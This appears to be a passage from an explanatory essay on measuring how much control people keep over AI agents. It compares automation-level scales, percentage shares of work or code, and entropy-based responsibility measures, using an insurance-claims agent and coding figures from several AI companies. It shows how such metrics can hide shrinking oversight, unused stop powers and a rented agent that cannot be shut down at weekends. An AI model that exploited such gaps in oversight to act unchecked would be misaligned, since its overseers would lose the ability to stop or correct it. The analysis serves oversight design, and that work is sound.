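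| SAE J3016 | The user decides whether to engage the system; no approval of single manoeuvres | Immediate at Levels 1 to 3; the system may delay it at Levels 4 and 5 | Disengaging one vehicle's system; stopping a whole fleet not covered |
| Feng and colleagues | Required for suggested actions at L1 and consequential ones at L4; none at L5 | Direct takeover at L2, perhaps none at L3, none at L5 | Off-switch for all the agent's activity at L5; not specified at L1 to L4 |
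| Human Agency Scale | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Shutdown is the most neglected of the three. Only one scale includes an off-switch for an AI agent, and only at its highest level, even though an L4 agent can also go wrong between approvals.

### The claims agent on two scales

In month 1, the insurer's agent is at Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because no decision takes effect until a reviewer approves it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent is at L4, with the reviewers as approvers, because it never asks them for advice and only needs their sign-off.

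| Claims | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1, all 1,000 | Level 5 | L4 |
| Month 12, the 100 sent to reviewers | Level 5 | L4 |
| Month 12, the 900 settled alone | Level 8 | L5 |
| Month 12, the agent as a whole | No single level | L4 |

The 900 claims are at Level 8 because the supervisor sees only running totals, and anyone who wants to know what the agent did with a particular claim has to open its file. An assessor who thought the totals were an adequate report might choose Level 7.

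The scales give different results for how much has changed. Sheridan and Verplank's levels apply to one decision at a time, and for nine claims in ten, the level has risen from 5 to 8. Feng and colleagues describe a user's role across a whole job, and an agent that works alone except when it needs approval is a clear example of L4. The insurer could therefore truthfully report L4 in both months, although coverage has fallen from 100% to 10%.

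Splitting the claims into two groups shows the change on both scales, but the labels still don't fit perfectly. An L5 observer has only an off-switch, whereas the insurer's supervisor can also pause the agent. In month 1, the reviewers can replace any recommendation with their own decision, which is closer to an L2 collaborator's power. An assessor might therefore choose L2 based on the reviewers' powers, but would choose L4 based on when the agent seeks help. For a system like this, the assessor should report the level of each group of claims and the number of claims in it.

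### Why levels can't be averaged

Levels rank systems but don't measure the distance between them, so the step from Level 5 to Level 6 may not be the same size as the step from Level 6 to Level 7. If an agent needed approval for half its decisions (Level 5) and reported the other half afterwards (Level 7), its average would be Level 6. That would suggest the agent acts unless someone vetoes a decision in advance, though none of its decisions work that way.

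The insurer's average level in month 12 is 7.7. If the agent sent 200 claims to reviewers instead of 100, the average would be 7.4, but a difference of 0.3 levels has no clear meaning. Reporting "100 claims at Level 5 and 900 at Level 8" avoids this problem and takes only a few more words. The same caution applies to Anthropic's score for agent autonomy, which runs from 1 to 10.

Shao and colleagues average workers' ratings for each task, as researchers often do with five-point survey answers. This works reasonably well when the ratings are close together. But if half the workers chose H1 and half chose H5, the average would be H3, an equal partnership, which none of them chose. The experts also agreed only moderately on which levels were feasible (0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Small differences between tasks on this scale may therefore reflect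 who rated them.

Braun and colleagues reviewed 14 scales, only one of which was quantitative. They propose a continuous measure of their own that, like some other measures, expresses control as a share.

### Making sense of the situation

A more serious criticism is that levels describe who decides and acts, while many failures begin when people no longer understand what is happening. Tsamados and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces and reported targets that didn't exist. An investigation found that operators often lost track of what was in the air, that training standards were missing and that procedures for autonomous operation were unclear. In the accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and on Air France flight 447 from Rio to Paris, the operators couldn't work out why their systems had failed or what to do.

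Tsamados and colleagues describe how human oversight can get worse over time. People who rarely take part in a task lose skill, miss warning signs and become complacent, so they intervene badly when they have to. The organisation may then conclude that people are the problem and automate more. On a scale of automation levels, this looks like any other increase in automation.

Manheim and Homewood attribute the problem to how levels simplify a model by the military strategist John Boyd, in which people observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting, or making sense of what one has observed, accounts for most of the complexity in Boyd's model, but levels focus on deciding and acting. In month 12, "Level 5" correctly describes who approves the insurer's 100 difficult claims, but reviewers who no longer see ordinary claims may gradually lose their sense of what an unusual one looks like.

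Circumstances can change too. After a flood, the insurer might receive many claims of a kind that the agent handles badly, and somebody would need to notice and send more of them to reviewers. Tsamados and colleagues argue that a fixed division of tasks is too rigid for this. They favour treating people and AI systems as a team that can rearrange its work, although they acknowledge that this also has obstacles.

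The criticism is more damaging to some uses of levels than to others. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and can make predictions that conflict with what happens in practice. This is a strong reason not to infer from a level how well people will perform, but a much weaker objection to using a level to record who has the authority to approve a payment.

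### Shared control

Some systems let a person and a machine control the same thing at the same time. Braun and colleagues describe a car approaching a stationary one from 150 metres away. At 100 metres, the accelerator pushes back against the driver's foot. At 50 metres, the car begins to brake, gently enough at first for the driver to overrule it. At 30 metres, it makes an emergency stop whatever the driver does.

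No SAE level describes how the driver's influence shrinks to nothing within 70 metres. At Level 1, either the driver or the system steers while the other controls speed, but in this car both control speed. J3016 also excludes emergency braking from its levels because it is momentary. A car can therefore take all control of its speed away from the driver without changing level.

Other scales do include shared control. Endsley and Kaber's ten-level scale from 1999 has a level for it, and an L2 user can work on the same document as the agent. But an assessor who knows that control is shared still doesn't know who prevails in a disagreement. If a reviewer and the insurer's agent could both edit a payment before it went out, the assessor would need to check whose figure the customer received.

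### What levels are good for

The main argument for levels is that they make duties easy to state and remember. A driver who knows that a feature is Level 2 knows to watch the road, and a driver who knows that it is Level 3 knows to be ready for a request to take over. A vaguer label could leave drivers unsure which duty applied. This is a good reason for J3016 to insist on separate levels even though technology varies continuously. Someone who worked on the 2021 revision told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, that there was no such thing as "Level 2-Plus".

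The same person called J3016 a convention that could have been different, but said that without it people would lack the language to argue about it. In its tenth-anniversary report, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), SAE also credits the standard with giving engineers a common terminology. SAE is not a neutral judge of its own standard, but critics use its terms too. Braun and colleagues argue that shared control doesn't fit the SAE levels, and they need those levels to explain the mismatch.

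This defence works best for scales that attach a duty to each level. J3016 does so by specifying who must take over, whereas Level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale assigns no duty to anyone. SAE International describes the J3016 levels as technical and not legal, so drivers can use them to learn what the design requires of them, but the levels can't determine who is liable after a crash.

The insurer can get the same benefit by adding duties to its labels. For the 900 claims, an entry might read: "Sheridan and Verplank Level 8. The supervisor on duty must pause the agent if the totals look wrong. The IT department can stop it on every server. There is no record of a drill for either action." A manager could read this quickly and would probably then check who is on duty at night.

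## Expressing each party's share as a percentage

Percentages avoid the main arithmetical problem with levels because the step from 50% to 60% is as large as the step from 60% to 70%. An assessor can therefore average them, plot them over time and compare two systems. But control has no unit of its own, so the assessor has to count something else, such as claims, tasks, degrees of steering or lines of code. That choice can change the result more than redesigning the system would.

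### Counting claims, money and hours

The simplest way to calculate the AI's share is to divide the number of units it handles by the total. In month 12, the insurer's agent settles 900 of 1,000 claims alone, so its share is 90%. Counting other units from the same period gives different shares.

| Unit | Agent | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 90% | 10% |
| Money claimed | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 75% (30 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |
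| Hours of work | 84% (168 of 201) | 16% (33 of 201) |

The first two rows differ because the insurer sends its larger claims to the reviewers. On average, a claim a reviewer reads is worth six times as much as one the agent settles alone. An assessor worried about the insurer's losses should therefore count money, while one worried about claimants should count claims, because a family with a small claim needs a correct decision as much as a business with a large one.

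The third row makes the reviewers look worse than they are. They handle a tenth of the claims and let through a quarter of the wrong decisions, but their 100 claims contained 20 of the agent's 50 errors before review.

The reviewers' hours fell from 100 to about 33 over the year. To express those hours as a share, the assessor has to compare them with the agent's running time, as in the last row, but running time is a poor guide to authority. If a new version of the agent did the same work in half the time, its share of the hours would fall from 84% to 72%, though it would still settle the same 900 claims alone.

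OpenAI reports that its research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, which gives the agents about 76% of the combined time. Popular AI points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) that this measures how long agents run, not how many experiments succeed. It also doesn't measure supervision. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, and three agents that each run for eight hours add three workdays whether the researcher watches all of them or none.

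Every count of this type also ignores volume. If the insurer grew tenfold and kept the same split, the agent's share would stay at 90%, but the wrong decisions that no reviewer sees would rise from 30 a week to 300. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. The paper is about AI systems that do AI research, which can produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to review in the same time. The gap can therefore grow while the percentage stays the same, because the percentage covers only the oversight that people achieve.

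### Weighting the tasks

Counting treats every unit as equally important. In 1998, Wei, Macwan and Wieringa proposed a share that doesn't. As Braun and colleagues summarise it, the assessor lists the tasks, gives each a weight for its complexity, criticality and difficulty, and marks it as automated or not. Then:

automated share = weights of the automated tasks ÷ weights of all tasks

Suppose the insurer's assessor divides the handling of one claim in month 1 into five tasks. The agent does four, and the reviewer does the fifth, which is making the decision. The table uses three invented sets of weights, none of them unreasonable.

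| Task | Who does it | Equal weights | By difficulty | By possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the documents | Agent | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Look up the policy | Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decide | Reviewer | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Send the payment | Agent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Write the letter | Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Automated share | | 80% | 50% | 25% |

The insurer could therefore describe the same process as mostly automated or mostly human. The weights also determine how large the change over the year looks. By month 12, the agent does all five tasks for 900 claims and four of the five for the other 100. With equal weights, the automated share rises from 80% to 98%, or 18 percentage points. With weights that reflect possible harm, it rises from 25% to 92.5%, or 67.5 points. A manager who had used equal weights might conclude that the agent's role had grown only modestly over the year.

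The list of tasks matters as much as the weights. If the assessor split "write the letter" into drafting, proofreading and sending, the equal-weights share for month 1 would rise from 80% to 86% without any change to the system. The formula also can't represent a task that both parties do. In month 1, both the reviewer and the agent open the documents, and if the assessor therefore marked that task as not automated, the share would fall to 60%. Braun and colleagues make a related criticism, that the formula works only where work divides into discrete tasks, which steering a car does not.

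These problems are manageable if the aim is to compare versions of one system. The people who do the work can set the weights before anyone calculates a result. The assessor can then keep the weights and the list fixed, and report the share under at least two sets of weights. Comparing two companies' shares is much harder to justify when each company has chosen its own weights and list.

Stopping the agent isn't on the list because nobody does it in an ordinary week. The assessor could add it as a sixth task, but it isn't clear what weight it should have, because the weights describe work and a stop switch that nobody needs to press involves none.

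### Blending two inputs

Some shared-control systems, such as a robot arm that a person guides with a joystick while software corrects the movement, combine both parties' inputs into one command:

output = (1 − *a*) × human input + *a* × AI input

The AI's share, *a*, runs from 0, where the person has sole control, to 1, where the AI does. This share is built into the system and an engineer can read it from the code, so it is the least ambiguous one in this section, but it is also easy to misunderstand.

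Suppose *a* is 0.8 in a car. The driver sees a pedestrian and steers 10° to the right, but the AI steers 10° to the left. Counting right as positive, the output is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6, so the car goes 6° to the left. The driver's one-fifth share of the control changes the car's direction by 4°, but it doesn't give the driver a veto, and the car still goes the wrong way.

The driver could steer harder. They would have to steer 40° to the right to make the car go straight, and 90° to make it go 10° to the right. Whether they can depends on the limits of the controls. If the system accepts no more than 30° from the driver, the car still goes 2° to the left even at full steering. In general, a person can cancel the AI's input only if their own input can be *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) times as large, which is 4 times when the AI's share is 0.8 and 9 times when it is 0.9. A person with a 20% share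 can therefore overrule small AI inputs but not large ones, so an assessor needs to know each party's maximum input as well as *a*.

The share has no effect when the two agree. If both steer 10° to the left, the car goes 10° to the left whatever *a* is. A year of uneventful driving could therefore pass without any sign of who would win a disagreement. The entropy measure in the next section is instead based on how much the person changes the outcome.

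A blend can also be worse than either input. If a driver steers right around a tree and an AI with an equal share steers left, the car will hit the tree. Blending suits quantities where a value in the middle is acceptable, such as a gentle correction within a lane. It makes little sense for the insurer. If a reviewer wanted to pay a $1,000 claim in full and the agent wanted to refuse it, giving the agent a share of 0.8 would produce a payment of $200, which neither of them thinks the claimant is owed.

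Many systems change the AI's share, *a*, as they run, and people then report its average over time. An average of 0.8 over ten minutes could mean that the AI's share was 0.8 throughout, or that the AI had sole control for eight minutes and the driver for two. In the first case, the driver can always nudge the car but may never be able to overrule the AI. In the second, the driver has full control for two minutes but can't respond if the pedestrian appears while the AI has sole control. The assessor should report the lowest share the person had and how long it lasted, because the average shows neither.

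### Counting the options a person has left

The measure that Braun and colleagues propose concerns what a person could do, not what they did. This brings it closer than the other schemes to the power to intervene. Its basic form is short:

automation = 1 − (options with automation ÷ options in manual control)

If the automation leaves the person's options as they were, the result is 0. If it leaves none except the one it has chosen itself, the result is 1. The difficulty is in counting options where there are infinitely many, as there are for a car's acceleration. For any given moment, the calculation goes as follows:

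1. For each acceleration the car could have, find the least effort with which the driver can bring it about.
2. Convert the effort into a score. An effortless acceleration scores 1, an impossible one scores 0, and the score falls exponentially in between.
3. Find the accelerations that take the least effort, and measure how widely the others spread around them. Each counts in proportion to its score and to the square of its distance from the nearest of these easy options.
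4. Divide this spread by the spread without automation, and subtract the result from 1.

The spread is wide when the driver can easily do many different things, and narrow when the automation has made one option easy and the rest hard or impossible. The method can therefore describe a pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot, which no SAE level can. It also needs no panel of experts to rate the system, so two engineers who agree on the inputs should get the same number.

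Braun and colleagues apply it to a simulation in which their car approaches a stationary car from 150 metres away. They compare three versions, which they say differ only in how the accelerator resists the driver.

| System | Resistance from the accelerator | Average automation |
|---|---|---|
| A | From 100 metres before the obstacle | 0.56 |
| B | Twice as strong as A's | 0.57 |
| C | As strong as B's, from 130 metres | 0.64 |

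The order is plausible, since C restricts the driver more than B, and B more than A. However, the average for A combines three different situations. The automation is 0 for the first 50 metres, rises over the next 70 and is 1 for the last 30, where the driver has no options left. Those last 30 metres are a fifth of the distance, so they contribute only 0.2 to the average. A car that left the driver with 44% of their options all the way would have the same average of 0.56, even though its driver would always have some options.

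The averages also don't help compare the cars over the stretch that matters most for override. If all three cars start their emergency stop at the same point, the differences between 0.56, 0.57 and 0.64 come entirely from the accelerator. A buyer who chose A for its low score, wanting to keep the power to overrule the car, would get a softer pedal but still have no control over the same 30 metres.

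These averages are over distance, and an average over time would give more weight to the end. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres a second until the emergency stop, then slows evenly and halts just before the obstacle. The first 120 metres take 6 seconds and the last 30 take 3, so the driver is powerless for a fifth of the distance but a third of the time.

Braun and colleagues give formulas for both kinds of average. They warn that an average over a test drive depends heavily on the scenario and may be biased. They prefer to average over a defined range of situations, which they consider impartial, but someone still has to define that range. If the simulation had started 300 metres from the obstacle instead of 150, the extra distance would have been under manual control, and system A's average would have halved to 0.28 without any change to the car.

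Averaging over the parts of a system can also give different systems the same score. Braun and colleagues average the score over all the movements a vehicle can make, and then over all the vehicles in a group. A fleet with nine manual cars and one that ignores its driver completely would score 0.1, but so could a fleet of ten cars that each offer a little assistance.

Even at a single moment, the measure reflects how many options a person has but not which ones. In the example, a given effort counts the same whether the driver uses it to accelerate or to brake. A car that lets its driver brake freely but not accelerate scores 0.5, because the driver has lost half the options. A car that lets its driver accelerate freely but not brake also scores 0.5, even though its driver cannot stop.

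The measure also leaves out the person's understanding, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge. They restrict the measure to actions because they think psychological factors, such as how people take in information and make decisions, are not yet understood well enough to quantify. If the insurer's reviewers started reading summaries instead of files, their score would stay at 0, the score for full manual control, because they could still pay or refuse any claim in front of them.

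### AI-written code at Google and Anthropic

Software companies publish the most percentages of this kind, usually for the share of their code that AI writes. The Decoder reports that Google's share was 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Someone who saw only these figures might expect people to be doing almost none of Google's programming within another year.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that humans remain involved in the company's AI research, and that AI has automated some components of it but has not significantly accelerated it as a whole.

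Both percentages can be true because they measure different things. The 75% is the share of code that AI wrote. The 88% is the share of changes in which a person was involved at all, and each change may contain many lines. Suppose programmers make 100 changes of 100 lines each. In 12 changes, an AI agent does everything. In each of the other 88, a person gives directions and writes about 28 lines, and the AI writes about 72. The AI has then written 75% of the lines, and a person has taken part in 88% of the changes. The two figures add up to 163% because most changes count towards both.

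The two figures also have different thresholds for involvement. A change counts towards the 88% if a person steers or contributes to it, so an engineer who types a one-sentence request may count as much as one who rewrites half the code. A low threshold raises the share of whichever party it applies to. If Google published the share of changes to which AI contributed anything, that figure would probably also be high, and would give the opposite impression.

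Neither percentage describes who can block a change. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google says its engineers approve the AI's code, so the engineers' share of that power could be 100%. This would be the most relevant of the three percentages for override, provided the engineers read what they approve. Google has not publicly explained whether its 75% counts lines, suggestions or whole changes, so outsiders can't calculate how much the engineers would have to read.

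Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more. The two figures differ because they use different denominators. The leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covers only lines merged to production.

People did not write all of the remaining 20%. Anthropic explains that its method of attributing code to Claude has gaps, and that the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. The human share is therefore less than 20%, by an unknown amount. The same could be true of any company that measures one party's share and leaves readers to infer the other's by subtraction.

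Percentages can also hide large changes in volume. By Anthropic's figures, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when Claude's share was still tiny. Suppose that engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them written by people. By 2026 the total would be 800 lines, of which Claude wrote more than 640. People's share would have fallen from nearly 100% to less than 20%, but they could still be writing as many lines as before. There would also be eight times as much code to check.

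Anthropic says human code review is now a bottleneck, and it has given part of the job to an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same problem in records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger proportion of code updates needed revision. Because firms adopted the agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them, which makes it more likely that the agents caused the change. A company's share of AI-written code would rise during such a period, but that percentage would not reflect the extra work people were doing as reviewers.

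Other published figures use different units. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes internal documents in which Meta aimed for 55% of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted". Meta also expected 65% of engineers in some teams to use AI, a share of people rather than work. In a survey by the software company Sonar, which EconoTimes also covers, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

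| Figure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 75% | Code that AI generated | New code |
| Google DeepMind, 88% | Changes that a human steered or contributed to | Code changes |
| Anthropic, over 80% | Lines attributed to Claude | Lines merged to production |
| Meta, 55% (a target) | Changes made with an agent's help | Code changes in certain groups |
| Sonar, 42% | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted | Code that respondents contributed, by their own estimate |
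| OpenAI, 46% | Tasks that agents finished without human help | Research tasks of two to four hours |

Ranking these organisations by their percentages would be a mistake. Sonar's 42% includes code that AI only assisted with, so it would presumably be lower under Google's definition.

A share measured by counting tasks also depends on the mix of tasks. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The same agents would have a success rate of about 74% on a set of 90 checks and 10 coding tasks, but about 30% on a set of 10 checks and 90 coding tasks. Success without help also isn't evidence about control, because a person may have been watching the whole time, ready to step in.

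Chan and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough and companies should combine several with different weaknesses. For oversight, they suggest starting with how often AI is used in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time and what permissions AI systems have. The first two would correct much of what is misleading about a share of code, because they would show whether people still made the important choices and had time to review. A list of permissions is more like a table of powers than a share, and it is the only one of the three that directly records what an AI system can do without asking.

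### Two agents with the same 80/20 split

A party's power to stop work can be separate from its share of the work. Train passengers do none of the driving, but any of them can pull the emergency handle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar separation in the company's research, where agents do a growing part of the daily work while people set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. If that description is accurate, the agents' 76% share of the combined workdays gives them no authority over a pause. The 76% figure also doesn't show that a pause would work.

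Suppose two other insurers each receive 1,000 claims a week, all for the same amount. At each insurer, an agent working round the clock settles 800 claims alone, and reviewers decide the other 200. The split is 80/20 by claims, by money and by options, since the reviewers have no options on the 800 claims and every option on the 200. If the assessor gives every claim the same weight, the agent's weighted share is also 80%.

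The first insurer runs the agent on its own servers and holds every payment for an hour. A supervisor is always on duty and can cancel held payments and shut down every copy of the agent. The second insurer rents its agent from a supplier, and payments go out immediately. Its supervisor has a "stop" button, but it only closes the window in which staff watch the agent work. To shut the agent down, the insurer has to call the supplier, whose support desk is closed at weekends.

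At 5 pm on a Friday, both agents start paying claims they should refuse. The first insurer can stop its agent as soon as the supervisor notices, although it would need to run a drill to find out how long the shutdown takes. The second insurer's supervisor can see the payments but cannot stop them before the support desk opens at 8 am on Monday, and by then the agent has settled another 300 claims.

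## Measuring how much the human changes the outcome

None of the percentages so far depends on whether people change anything. A reviewer who approves every recommendation gets the same share of the claims as one who overturns a tenth of the recommendations. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that would distinguish these reviewers. They call it a measure of human responsibility, meaning a person's average contribution to outcomes, not their duties or whether they deserve blame.

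### Uncertainty in bits

The measure comes from information theory. Entropy, or H, is the average uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the outcome of an insurance claim if the insurer pays half of its claims and refuses the other half. If the insurer paid 95% of them, somebody who always guessed "paid" would rarely be wrong, and the entropy would be only 0.29 bits. If it paid every claim, the outcome would be certain and the entropy would be 0.

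When there are two possible outcomes and one of them has probability *p*, the formula is:

H = −*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing after learning another. Suppose the insurer pays half its claims, and the person guessing the outcomes learns what the agent recommended for each one. If the reviewers always follow the agent, no uncertainty remains. If they overturn 5% of its recommendations to pay and 5% of its recommendations to deny, the recommendation matches the outcome 95% of the time and 0.29 bits remain. If they toss a coin for every claim, the recommendation doesn't help predict the outcome, and the full 1 bit remains.

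Douer and Meyer divide the uncertainty that remains by the uncertainty there was to begin with:

human share = H(outcome given everything the automation observed, inferred and chose) ÷ H(outcome)

In the model, all the remaining uncertainty comes from the person. The person's share is 0 if someone who knew everything on the automation's side could predict every outcome, and 1 if that knowledge would not help at all.

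### The claims agent's score

The table applies the formula to the insurer, on the assumption that payments and refusals stay balanced in both months and that reviewers overturn both kinds of recommendation equally often.

| | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that reviewers read (coverage) | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (10%) |
| Recommendations they change | 50 (5% of those read) | 20 (20% of those read) |
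| Uncertainty left about a claim they read | 0.29 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Uncertainty left about an average claim | 0.29 bits | 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.07 bits |
| Uncertainty about the outcome to begin with | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Human share | 0.29 | 0.07 |

By month 12, coverage falls to a tenth of its month 1 level, while the human share falls only to a quarter of its month 1 level, because the reviewers read far fewer claims but change a larger proportion of those they read. Coverage also makes month 1 look like complete human control, although anyone who knew the agent's recommendations could have predicted 95% of the decisions.

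People changed the decision on 5% of the claims, but the share is 0.29 because even rare changes create a good deal of uncertainty. The share is therefore not the fraction of claims that people decided. It also depends on the mix of outcomes, so two insurers whose reviewers overturn recommendations at the same rate can get quite different scores. If the agent recommended paying 90% of claims and reviewers still overturned 5% of each kind of recommendation, the share would be 0.49, because the outcome would be less uncertain to begin with.

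The assessor also has to decide what to count as part of the automation. In month 12, the agent chooses which claims to send to reviewers. An assessor who left this choice out would know only that people changed 2% of all recommendations, and would get a share of 0.14, twice the correct figure.

Adding detail can only lower the share, so the 0.29 for month 1 is an upper limit. If all 50 changes had been among 250 claims that the agent marked as doubtful, the share would be 0.18. But too much detail makes the result meaningless. No two claim files are identical, so if the assessor treated each file as a separate case, every case would have one outcome and the share would be 0 whatever the reviewers did. The assessor therefore has to group similar claims, keep enough claims in each group, and report the grouping with the result.

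The model also assumes that only the automation and the person affect the outcome. If a faulty bank connection blocked some payments at random, the formula would count those failures as human influence. The model assumes stable behaviour too, which learning or fatigue can disrupt. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilises. For the insurer, a single figure for the whole year would not describe month 1 or month 12.

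### Having the final say but little influence

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon system that detects objects, classifies each one as a target or not, and attacks the targets. An operator makes the final decision about each object and can order an attack that the system advises against. The operator also has independent evidence. For example, the operator might see what an object looks like, while the system relies on its electromagnetic signature.

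The analysis assumes that the operator knows how good the system is and combines the two sources of evidence perfectly. The operator's share then depends mainly on how well the operator and the system can each distinguish targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer measure this ability by the distance between the average readings for targets and for other objects, relative to the spread of the readings.

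| Ability to distinguish targets | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Operator's more than three times the system's | Close to 100% |
| Equal, and both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, and both high | 40–60% |
| System's more than twice the operator's | Below 20% |
| System's more than three times the operator's | Close to 0 |

A weak operator with a system three times as good normally has a share below 10%. The exception is when the operator and the system's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. If their thresholds for attacking are very different, the operator has good reason not to follow the system's advice, and the operator's share rises to between 40% and 50%.

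Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and they propose their measure as a way to gauge what the weapons debate calls meaningful human control. Their analysis is good evidence that authority does not guarantee influence, since the operator has the same authority in every row of the table. It is much weaker evidence that the authority is worthless. An operator with a share close to 0 follows the system because it is usually right, but could still refuse the next attack.

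### Predicted, measured and perceived shares

Real people don't combine evidence perfectly. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of students in two experiments at Tel Aviv University. (Anyone who wants to copy the formula should use the 2018 paper, because this one misprints the numerator.)

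The students played quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. They judged 100 items with each of two systems, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

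In the first experiment, 30 of the 60 students had a hard version of the task, in which an ideal judge working alone would be right 69% of the time. The other 30 had an easier version, in which an ideal judge would be right 87% of the time. Every student worked with two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%.

In the second experiment, 30 new students did the hard version with two systems that were equally good at distinguishing defective items from good ones. One used the threshold that would suit the students. The other was much more cautious and flagged nearly all the defective items, but also 65% of the good ones.

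Afterwards, the students answered three questions about how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages.

| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Perceived contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | 87% accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | 69% accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | 87% accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
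| Hard (second experiment) | Matching threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Cautious threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model predicted the order of the groups well, with a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages, but some of its predictions were far off. When students with the hard task used a good system, their share was 46% in one experiment and 43% in the other, while the model had predicted 12% both times. Douer and Meyer found that these students overestimated their own ability. In the first experiment, the students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

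A larger human share can therefore mean worse decisions. The insurer shouldn't make a higher share a target for its reviewers, because they could reach it by overturning more recommendations, whether or not they had good reason to.

The students' own ratings tracked their measured shares closely, with a correlation of 0.94 between the group averages. However, the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what they had contributed. If the insurer asked its reviewers how much they mattered, their answers would probably partly reflect their opinion of the agent.

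These results come from a simple task with immediate feedback, and most of the students were studying engineering. The insurer's reviewers may learn about a wrong decision only weeks later, if at all, so they could well misjudge their own ability more than the students did.

### Random changes and careful agreement

The next table shows the scores that different reviewers would get in month 1 if each handled all 1,000 claims.

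| What the reviewer does | Human share |
|---|---|
| Reads every file and changes 50 recommendations | 0.29 |
| Changes 50 recommendations at random | 0.29 |
| Tosses a coin for every claim | 1 |
| Reads every file and agrees every time | 0 |
| Approves every recommendation unread | 0 |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0 |

The coin gets the highest score because the agent's recommendations don't help predict how it lands. The contrary reviewer changes every outcome but gets 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision. So a score of 0 doesn't always mean the outcomes would have been the same without the person.

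Douer and Meyer reply to part of this by distinguishing a person's duties from their causal contribution, and by saying that the model describes human involvement without recommending a particular form of it. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of random changes, since influence is different from accuracy and an assessor can test separately whether the changes are correct. It is less satisfying in the case of the reviewer who reads every file and agrees. The insurer pays that reviewer partly because they would have objected if something had been wrong, and the score doesn't reflect that.

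Another ratio does give people credit for agreeing with the AI. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) divides the information that a text shares with the human's input by the total information in the text. Applied to the average claim, the same idea gives the reviewers a share of 1 in month 1, because their decisions determine every outcome. In month 12 their share is 0.1, if the 900 claims they don't see are split evenly between payments and refusals. Both values are the same as coverage. An assessor who reports this ratio or the previous one should say who gets the credit when the person and the AI agree, because the two ratios differ on this.

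### Powers that nobody used

In month 12, the supervisor can pause the agent and the IT department can stop it. If neither ever does, the insurer's human share would still be 0.07 without those powers. The two insurers with the 80/20 split would also get equal scores if their reviewers made the same changes, even though only one of them can stop its agent on a Friday evening.

A power that the supervisor rarely uses also has little effect on the human share. If the supervisor blocked one of the 900 payments and refusals that the agent settles alone each week, the share would rise by about 0.01. The increase would be the same for a $100 claim as for a $1 million claim, because the formula counts outcomes without weighting them by cost.

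In Douer and Meyer's weapon system, an operator in the loop authorises each attack, while an operator on the loop can abort it. Both get the same score if they make the same decisions, which Douer and Meyer present as a sign that the difference between the two roles is sometimes smaller than people think. But their comparison leaves out time. If the operator is distracted, the in-the-loop system holds fire and the on-the-loop system attacks.

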